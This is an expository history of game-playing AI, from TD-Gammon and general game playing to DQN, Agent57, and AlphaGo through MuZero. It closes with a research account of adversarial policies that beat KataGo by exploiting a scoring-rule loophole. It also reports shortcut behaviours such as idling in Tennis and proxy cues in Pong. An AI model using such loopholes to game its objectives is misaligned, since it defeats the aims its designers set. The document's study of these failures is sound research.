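TD-Gammon's success does not seem to have come from its learning method alone, because the same method did not work as well on other board games. Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, observed that it had led to no similar breakthrough in any of them. Ten years later, Matthews (2006), in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games*, still described the results in chess and Go as "little success".

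Tesauro had expected trouble applying TD-Gammon's method to chess. Dice push a backgammon program into a wide variety of positions, whereas a chess program playing itself can repeat a narrow range of games and develop a bad strategy that happens to work against its own bad play. Two random chess players could also move pieces back and forth for a very long time without producing a result to learn from. A small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, but moving one chess pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, and a chess piece's value depends heavily on the pieces around it. The easy linear stage of learning that gave TD-Gammon its start is therefore much less useful in chess.

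In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first tried a fairly direct copy of Tesauro's approach on a small 9×9 board, with some moves chosen at random to replace the variety that dice supply in backgammon. The program needed 659,000 games to become slightly better than Wally, a weak free program. They then designed a network around the structure of Go. It treated black and white alike, applied the same pattern detectors all over the board, and predicted who would own each point at the end as well as the overall result. This network surpassed Wally after 3,000 games of self-play.

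The network did better still when it trained against other programs. After about 2,000 games against Wally and 1,000 against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, it could reliably beat the commercial program at a low setting. The researchers had to change opponents partway because the network had begun to learn Wally's habits at the expense of its general play. In backgammon the program had played against itself, but here people were choosing the opponents again, and they had also built their knowledge of Go into the network's design. Two decades later, self-play with much larger networks and tree search produced the strongest Go programs.

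### Barney Pell's METAGAME

TD-Gammon worked out for itself how to judge positions, but Tesauro still knew which game it would play. In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) thought that knowing the game in advance made most results in computer game-playing hard to interpret. He wrote that researchers "usually wind up doing most of the interesting game analysis", so a win might be evidence of the programmer's intelligence rather than the program's.

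He illustrated the problem with a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each win against skilled opponents. If the game is chess, the researcher can use the best existing chess program. For other games, the field could recommend fast alpha-beta search, but that needs an evaluation function, and there was little general advice on how to design one. Learning programs were not much help either, because most needed a strong player to learn from.

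Pell's solution was to test programs on games that did not exist when the programs were written. A public generator would create new games, and the programs would receive the rules and compete without further help from their makers. He suggested 24 hours for studying a new game. He preferred a generator to human designers because researchers could inspect it and know what kinds of games to expect, while a creative designer might produce anything. *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes the generator he built, which picks the board size, how pieces move and other details according to set probabilities. Its range includes chess, checkers, shogi and Chinese chess.

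He also wrote METAGAMER, a program for the contest that analyses the rules of a game and constructs an evaluation function for it. Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, reports that the knowledge in METAGAMER was useful in games he had not known in advance. In chess and checkers, the program derived some strategies that other programmers had coded by hand. Pell had still chosen the class of games and supplied the general principles behind the analysis. With his method, people no longer had to analyse each game separately, but they still had to understand what chess-like games have in common.

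### The General Game Playing competition

A regular contest of this kind began in 2005, when a group at Stanford University launched the International General Game Playing Competition at a major AI conference. The first prize was $10,000. The organisers wrote the games themselves, often as variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

Each program receives the rules in a logical language, without the name of the game. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the rule that player *Y* may mark the cell in row *M* and column *N* if it is blank and it is *Y*'s turn looks like this:

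`legal(Y, mark(M, N)) <= true(cell(M, N, b)) & true(control(Y))`

Other rules describe the starting position, the effect of each move, how the game ends and what each result is worth. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) gives the length of a full description as under 50 lines for tic-tac-toe and several hundred for chess. A program gets a set time to study the rules and then a time limit for each move, usually tens of seconds.

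The first winner, Cluneplayer, used this study time to play practice games and decide how much weight to give rules of thumb, such as limiting the opponent's moves. That rule hurt its play in the 2006 final. The game was a form of checkers in which players had to capture whenever they could, so the best way Cluneplayer found to limit its opponent's moves was to give away its own pieces.

The biggest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which computer Go programmers had recently introduced. A program using it plays many games to the end from the current position, choosing moves partly at random, and averages the results. It can compare moves without an evaluation function, which helps in a game it has never seen. CadiaPlayer, written by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson at Reykjavik University, won with this method in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and almost every later entrant used some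 version of it.

The winners were strong for programs that had only just received the rules. A person won the first demonstration match against a competition winner, but programs won all the others up to 2012. These matches are weak evidence of the programs' strength, since the human opponent was also new to the game. Genesereth and Björnsson give no results against specialised programs. The winners would almost certainly have lost to such programs at chess or checkers, because the winners' makers could not give them an opening book or an endgame database for a game they did not know was coming. Working through the rules as logic also slowed the winners' search, in some cases by orders of magnitude compared with translating the rules into a faster form.

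CadiaPlayer achieved a kind of agent transfer that Deep Blue could not, because the same program could play any game in the rule language. But the progress between competitions came from its developers and their rivals, who found better search methods and tuned their programs. The organisers had hoped from the start that programs would use lessons from one game in the next, but the method that won most often sampled each new game afresh.

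### Video games, and why the contests stayed small

The General Video Game AI competition extended the approach to simple arcade-style games in 2014. Instead of written rules, its programs got a simulator in which they could try out actions, and they had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The first winning entry, by Adrien Couëtoux, also relied on tree search. Programs could look up an action's effect in the simulator, so they skipped part of what a person has to learn in a new video game.

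None of this attracted nearly as much attention or money as chess. The General Game Playing competition drew only 10 to 15 entries a year. Genesereth and Björnsson blamed the name, which they thought made the work sound frivolous, and the organisers had considered calling it General Problem Solving. But the name can't explain much, because chess is also a game, and IBM designed custom chips to win at it. A more likely reason is that a newly written game has no famous champion to beat. A company that won at cylindrical checkers would have had to explain the game to the public, and the next year's contest would use new games, so there was no final victory to announce.

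Genesereth and Björnsson also conceded that the research had found little use outside the field. They hoped this would change as organisers chose games closer to real problems. They described a much harder version, in which a program would get only its sensors, its possible actions and a measure of success, and have to work out everything else. They did not expect anyone to work on it soon, but by the end of 2013 DeepMind had published a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score.

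## Fifty-seven Atari games and one learning algorithm, 2013 to 2020

DeepMind's program took up a challenge made up of many games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) had introduced software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and lets a program play all of them through one interface. The program receives the picture on the screen, chooses one of the 18 actions possible with a joystick and one button, and gets the change in the score as its reward. Researchers could therefore try the same learning method on dozens of games without rewriting it for each one.

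### Why Atari games

Companies and hobbyists had written more than 500 games for the console, including shooting, sports, puzzle and adventure games. The hardware is very simple, with 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. A modern computer can run the games at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times their normal speed, so a program can get a lot of practice quickly.

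Bellemare and colleagues wanted test tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble problems a program might face in practice, and made by someone independent of the researchers. Atari games met the last condition because their designers made them to challenge human players. In most competitions of the time, researchers had written the tasks, which reflected what they were already working on.

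This independence was limited, since researchers still chose the console, partly because they expected progress on it soon. The games also suited reinforcement learning in a way their designers had not planned, because a score that rises every few seconds is a convenient reward signal. From the start, learning programs did badly in games where points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores an underground maze.

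To stop researchers from fitting their methods to the test, the paper proposed tuning a method on five games and then trying it once on 50 others picked at random. This precaution proved useful in the paper itself, where one of the five learning methods did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. None of the five was strong, and in 15 of the 55 games none beat simple baselines such as choosing actions at random or repeating one action. In *Tennis*, the best policy was to do nothing, because a player can avoid losing points by not serving. Search programs that used the emulator to look ahead beat both the learners and the baselines in 49 of the 55 games, but they needed about 15 seconds to choose each action.

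Bellemare and colleagues also suggested that if programs mastered Atari, researchers should move on to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and so on up to current consoles. People would supply every benchmark in this sequence. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, later placed Atari and Go in the same series of challenges that the research community had devised and then overcome.

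### How the deep Q-network learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network (DQN). They started from TD-Gammon, although many researchers had concluded that its method worked only in backgammon. There was also a theoretical risk that combining this kind of learning with a neural network would make the estimates grow without limit. DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games DeepMind tried, and a human expert on three.

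A larger version followed in *Nature* in 2015. It shrinks each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four, because a single picture can't show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image, feed a layer of 512 units. The network produces one number for each action available in the game.

These numbers are Q-values, estimates of the total reward the program will collect if it takes a given action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ of 0.99 for every step of delay. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it also takes random actions to discover better ones. All its actions are random at the beginning, and one in ten is random after the first million frames.

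To improve the estimates, the program needs something to compare them with. Suppose it takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r*, and ends up in situation *s*′. The learning target is

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the maximum over the actions *a*′

If the game ends at that step, the target is *r*. Suppose the network had given the action a value of 5, the action earned 1 point, and the best action in the new situation also has a value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the gap of 0.95. Unlike TD-Gammon, which estimated the value of positions, DQN estimates the value of actions, so it can choose an action without using the rules to work out where that action will lead.

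Two additions kept this process stable. The first, experience replay, stores the last million steps in memory and trains the network on small random batches of them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would teach the network the same thing repeatedly. The program's current behavior would also limit what it could learn from. If it mostly moved left, for example, it would soon see little except the left side of the screen. With replay, each batch mixes experiences from many stages of training, and the program can use each experience several times. Performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

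The second addition, which the 2013 version lacked, is a target network. Neighbouring situations look alike, so raising the estimate for one often raises the estimate for the next, which raises the target too. The estimates and targets can then keep raising each other. DQN calculates targets with an older copy of the network and replaces the copy only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between replacements as the estimates move towards them.

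### What human level meant

DeepMind tried this version on 49 games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that it beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it did more than 75% as well as a professional games tester, which they counted as human level. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program learned to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it destroyed many bricks without being hit again. The program did worst, relative to the tester, on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

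DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games. All the networks had the same design and learning procedure, and each started from random weights. As Plaat notes, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

Each network practised for about 38 days of game time, while the human tester had about two hours with each game. DeepMind's researchers also tuned the learning rate and other settings by hand on five of the 49 games, then kept them fixed for the rest. People had also designed the network. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues built some of its design principles into much simpler linear programs and claimed state-of-the-art play without a deep network. That makes it harder to attribute all of DQN's success to what its networks learned.

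Scores in different games are not comparable, since one game may award a single point for something that earns hundreds in another. DeepMind therefore used a human-normalised score:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. There is no upper limit, which can make an average over many games misleading. In this invented example, the later program improves only at the game that the earlier one already played best, and neither can play the third game at all:

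| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Average | Average, capped at 100% per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | 150% | 90% | 0% | 80% | 63% |
| Later program | 900% | 90% | 0% | 330% | 63% |

DQN's first results have the same problem. By this formula, its 2013 scores average 143% over the seven games, but *Breakout* alone, at 560%, supplied more than half of the total. The program reached only 10% in *Q\*bert*, 6% in *Seaquest* and 11% in *Space Invaders*. With every game capped at 100%, the average is 54%.

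### Agent57 and the last six games

By 2020, programs had average scores many times the human level but still failed at some games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning program to exceed the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had a higher average score, about 5,660% against Agent57's 4,770%. But it beat the benchmark in only 51 games and did no better than random play in *Venture*.

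The remaining games were difficult for two reasons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring, so a program that tries actions at random finds nothing to learn from. In *Skiing*, the reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The program has to work out that missing a gate near the top of the slope made the final result worse.

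For the first problem, DeepMind's researchers gave the program a bonus for reaching situations unlike any it had seen, both in the current game and over its whole training. The program learns from the game's reward plus β times this bonus, where β sets the bonus's weight. For the second, they let the program give distant rewards more weight. With DQN's γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, compared with about 90% at 0.9999, the highest setting in Agent57. An earlier program beat the human benchmark at *Skiing* with this setting, but became very unstable when its makers used the setting for all the games.

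Agent57 avoids the compromise by learning 32 policies, each with its own β and γ. A controller tries them, tracks each one's recent game scores, and favours those that score highest. In some games it first chose policies that explore a lot, then moved to ones that play for points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe this as building a curriculum. The program made a choice that researchers used to make by hand, although they still specified the 32 options.

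The program passed the human benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, which is about two years and eight months of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Its benchmark was unusually demanding because the human score was close to the best possible, and even a perfect run would reach only 108%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark may underestimate what people can do, and that programs were still far from the best possible scores in some games.

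*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later program, MEME, that learned from much less play. In *Alien*, MEME averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged about 3,100 after a billion. Agent57 reached 253,000 after 90 billion frames. Even 200 million frames is about 38 days of play, the same amount DQN had for each game.

Between DQN and Agent57, researchers also learned which games their programs failed at, worked out why, and designed a remedy for each failure. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues measured their improvements on ten games they had selected as particularly hard. This was a sensible way to finish the set, but the opposite of the original plan to try each method once on unseen games. After years of such work, success in all 57 games was weaker evidence that a program could learn a 58th than it would have been in 2013.

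### Trained programs on altered games

An emulator responds to the same button presses in the same way every time, so a program might score well by memorising a sequence without reacting to the screen. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues criticised an earlier evolutionary method for depending on such sequences. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues raised concerns about the many different ways researchers were evaluating their programs. One remedy associated with their work is "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the program's previous action instead of its new choice, commonly with a probability of 25%. This makes memorised sequences unreliable, but the program is still tested on the game it trained on.

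A harder test is to change the game after training. *Schema Networks* (2017) used *Breakout* to compare A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method, with schema networks, which learn causal rules and use them to plan. A3C trained on the standard game and the schema networks on a smaller version. Both then had to play variations without further training, including one with an extra wall in the middle. The physics of the ball stayed the same, so a program that had learned those physics could in theory play every variation perfectly.

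The schema networks scored higher than A3C in all variations, even though A3C's figures were averages of its best two of five training runs. But A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of what DQN received. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learned rules can transfer than of how badly a fully trained Atari program would do.

In 2018 OpenAI held a contest in which programs could train on some levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and then had to play others they had not seen. It later released CoinRun and Procgen, which generate levels automatically, so researchers can keep some back for testing. But when a program does badly on a new level, it is hard to know whether it learned the wrong thing or the level was harder.

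In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues made Atari games easier. They could not edit the games' code, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In *Pong*, they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball was moving towards the program's paddle.

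The program played *Pong* worse when the opponent's paddle stopped moving, which exposed a shortcut. That paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so a program can judge the ball's height from it. Standard methods for finding which parts of the screen influence a program had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as if the program was following the ball.

The main experiment tested programs on about 30 variations of 17 games, after they had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. Every type of program lost a significant part of its score. Blüml and colleagues then compared programs with about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. The participants, who were not professional players, practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly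 in *Bank Heist*, and fell clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning programs, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15.

This comparison favours people in two ways. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most of the programs did badly on them, so the size of the gap isn't typical of all possible changes. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs could use only what they had already learned. But neither advantage explains why a program that can cross a busy road has trouble when the traffic stops.

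The results also varied with the program's design. IMPALA still averaged above the human benchmark on the variations, although its scores fell. Programs that first identify the objects on the screen were hardly affected by changes of colour, and one type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost only about 20% overall. Most changes to the way a game works still hurt these programs' performance.

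### What carried over from Atari

DQN's main achievement was that DeepMind could apply the same algorithm to 49 games, whereas Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue and Chinook each needed a person to work out what mattered in the game. People still had to help occasionally. In 2013 the program received only every fourth frame, and the lasers in *Space Invaders* blinked at a rate that made them invisible to it, so DeepMind's researchers gave it every third frame in that game. The 2015 version combined each frame with the one before it, which removed the flicker and let the researchers use the same frame interval for every game.

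The games also had more in common than their variety suggests. They all used the same screen, joystick and kind of score, and the program could restart them any number of times. Success across them is good evidence that the method would work in other simulated tasks with frequent rewards. It is weaker evidence for tasks outside a computer, where 38 days of practice must happen in real time and a mistake can break something.

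A network trained on one Atari game could not play a second, and it often did badly even on an easier version of the game it had learned. The 57 games tested how well a method learns, but they gave researchers little reason to build a program that remembered one game while learning the next.

DQN's methods are easier to trace than Deep Blue's, because later work reuses its definitions and equations directly. *Mobile robots exploration through cnn-based reinforcement learning* starts from the Atari formulation, with a screen picture as input and the game score as reward, and applies this kind of learning to robots that explore their surroundings. Cognitive scientists use deep Q-networks to study people. According to *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior*, the features these networks compute from a screen can help model how people act in continuous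 tasks, which are difficult to study with traditional experiments. In both cases, people had to adapt the method to a new problem. For the robots, they also had to decide what should count as a reward, which Atari's game designers had already done for DeepMind.

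## Go and the programs that followed AlphaGo, 2016 to 2020

DQN picked its actions without looking ahead, which was enough for most Atari games because short-term tactics win them. Go takes more planning because a game lasts about 150 moves, and a stone may matter a hundred moves after a player puts it down. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, therefore combined neural networks with tree search. Over the next four years, DeepMind built successors that did without much of the help people had given AlphaGo.

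### Why Go resisted the methods that won chess

The figures in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) work out at roughly 3 × 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and 5 × 10³⁵⁹ in Go. No program can search all of chess either, so size explains only part of Go's difficulty. Chess programs can play well without a full search because they can stop early and count the pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on fighting that hasn't started yet. Plaat writes that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn to judge positions from data.

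Monte Carlo tree search avoided the problem of judging unfinished positions by playing games out to the end, where the score is easy to count. By 2015 the best Go programs combined it with simple models that predicted expert moves, and had reached strong amateur level.

AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The two older works predate Monte Carlo tree search, so only the 2014 one, an article in *Wired*, could show what people expected shortly before the match. There were already signs of faster progress. Other researchers had trained neural networks to predict expert moves, and one of these, without any search, won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. A forecaster could easily have missed this sign because the network still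 lost most of its games.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind began AlphaGo's training with 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the human player had made in each position. The network was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. This kind of network is called a policy network because it gives every legal move a probability.

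The researchers then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of their games and, without using any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi.

AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on the human games, the network memorised their results and did badly on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. The researchers instead generated 30 million games of self-play and trained it on a single position from each.

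Monte Carlo tree search brings the networks together. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations. In every position *s* along the way, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), summing over all moves *b*

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the probability from the policy network, and *N* counts how often the search has tried the move. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. In this invented example, *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from the current position, so the square root is 10:

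| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 10 / 60 = 0.100 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.3 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 10 / 40 = 0.075 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.733 |

The next simulation follows C because the search has rarely tried it, even though C has the lowest average and the policy network gave it a low probability. If two more simulations leave C's average at 0.40, its total drops to about 0.60 and the search moves to B. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which at the point shown in the table is A.

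A simulation ends when it reaches a position outside the tree. The value network scores that position, and a much faster but weaker policy plays the game out from there. AlphaGo gave the two results equal weight and used them to update *Q* for every move on the path. AlphaGo could beat every other Go program with the value network alone, but it was stronger with both.

For *P*, the prior probability of each move in the search, the network trained on human games worked better than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wide range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The human records therefore remained useful even after self-play had produced a network that could beat the one trained only to imitate them.

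AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version that ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it used neural networks to choose which positions to examine.

### The match with Lee Sedol

In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. This version had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

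Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says that more than 200 million people watched the match. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he gives the most emphasis to move 37 in the second game, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The selection formula allows such moves because a move that people rarely play can still gain visits if its simulations keep ending well.

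Five games are a small sample, and Lee had won one of them. But in January 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, which left little doubt that the best Go player was now a program.

### AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained why DeepMind wanted to do without human knowledge, even though AlphaGo had just succeeded with it. For some problems, they wrote, such knowledge is unavailable, unreliable or too expensive. The new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also removed the hand-designed descriptions of the board and the fast playouts to the end of the game, as they reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network now gave both the move probabilities and the estimate of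 who would win.

The program learns by imitating its own search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search, after 1,600 simulations, has spent 60% of its visits on that move. Training shifts the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and can find still better moves. The network adjusts its weights θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

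In the first term, *v* is the network's prediction of the result and *z* is the actual result, +1 or −1. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities *p* approach the search's probabilities π. The last term penalises large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences that people play, then came to prefer some that no one had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons, only much later in training.

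DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. This comparison isolates the effect of human data better than the 100–0 match, in which AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training old and new networks on the same set of games. Using a type of network borrowed from image recognition and merging the policy and value networks each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After a longer run of 40 days, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee. Rating gains do not simply add up, but a large part of this improvement clearly came from researchers redesigning the network.

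The same tests measured how much the program relied on search. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, a little below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with search.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and more games

AlphaGo Zero still used facts about Go, including the symmetry of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, so the program could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero stopped using symmetry, allowed for draws, and used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi. It passed Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

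During those four hours, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the training games, which would have taken one of them more than two years. Another 64 newer TPUs trained the network.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero was much closer than Deep Blue to the program Shannon had hoped for, one that looked at fewer lines and chose them well. Stockfish ran on 64 threads of ordinary processors and AlphaZero on four TPUs, so their match was not a clean test of the two methods. In Go, AlphaZero faced only the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so its win did not show that it was the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

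AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out where each imagined move would lead. MuZero learned to do this itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. The first turns the board or the Atari screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game will go. Together they let the program search through sequences of imagined actions without consulting the rules.

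The hidden state does not have to resemble a board. Training runs the model through five consecutive actions from real play and corrects its predictions of the reward, the eventual result and the search's preferred moves. Anything that does not help these predictions can drop out of the model.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero. Its learned model still worked well when the program searched for 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero also beat R2D2, the previous best Atari program, in 42 of the 57 games. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the model was less accurate, and going beyond about 100 simulations per decision helped little. Schrittwieser and colleagues report an average of 4,999% of the human score, somewhat below the figure in the later comparison with Agent57.

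| Program | What DeepMind removed | Training | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | | Human games, then self-play, over several months | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed features, fast playouts | 3 days; 40 days for a larger version | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee; 89–11 for the larger version against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go's symmetries, most tuning for a single game | 700,000 steps for each game | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
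| MuZero (2019) | Rules for looking ahead | 1 million steps; 12 hours on Atari | Matched AlphaZero at board games; new best average on 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo Zero progressed so quickly that it came up in a 2017 debate about whether AI might improve itself very rapidly. But none of these programs changed its own learning algorithm, which researchers wrote and then rewrote between versions. Of this design work, DeepMind automated only the tuning of some of AlphaGo Zero's search settings, which an optimisation program adjusted after a preliminary run.

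People also defined success in AlphaGo Zero's training by choosing to score games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, because these give a clear result even when a game stops early and the usual Go rules do not. MuZero, like AlphaZero, had to train again from random weights for each game, and its method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

### How much knowledge was still built in

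DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, writes what a mind can do as a function of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge, and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and almost no *a*. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Programmers gave it tree search, the rules, the shape of the board, and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appears. Some of the 17 people who built it, including Fan Hui, knew Go very well.

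The two sides hardly differ on the facts, because Silver and colleagues had published their own list, which included the rules, the grid and the symmetries. They treated the learning algorithm and the tree search as general tools and counted only facts about Go as knowledge, while Marcus counted everything present before learning started. His count is more useful for judging whether the program could cope with an unfamiliar kind of problem, since someone would have to decide whether tree search suited that problem. By that standard, DQN, which had neither rules nor tree search, was closer to a blank slate than the later AlphaGo Zero.

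Marcus's argument that the extra structure helped is less secure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go, failed, and not reported it, but he had no evidence. He also thought that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either one alone. MuZero partly supports this view, since it kept convolution and tree search and added a model for predicting what happens next. But he had also written that the program depended entirely on programmers for the rules, and less than two years later MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules.

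Satinder Singh, who wrote the *Nature* commentary published with the AlphaGo Zero paper, drew a more favourable conclusion. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), he thought the results suggested that reinforcement learning could do much better than programs relying on human expertise. This is compatible with Marcus's account, because the program no longer needed human examples of play in Go but still depended on human decisions about how it should learn and search.

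### The weakness in KataGo

A program that trains only against itself encounters only the positions its own play produces. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, and its best network in 2022 had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics chip. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

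Their adversaries also learned by reinforcement and tree search, but played against a fixed copy of KataGo. During the search, an adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its move. A new adversary would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn little, so the researchers set up a curriculum that started with early versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

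The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It trained for about 20 days on one chip, 0.13% of what KataGo had used. It won by getting KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules, then passing too, which ended the game. A person would say that KataGo controlled most of the board, but KataGo had not removed a few hopeless enemy stones, so under these rules the territory around them did not count as KataGo's. This attack depended on a scoring rule that people had picked because it was convenient for computers.

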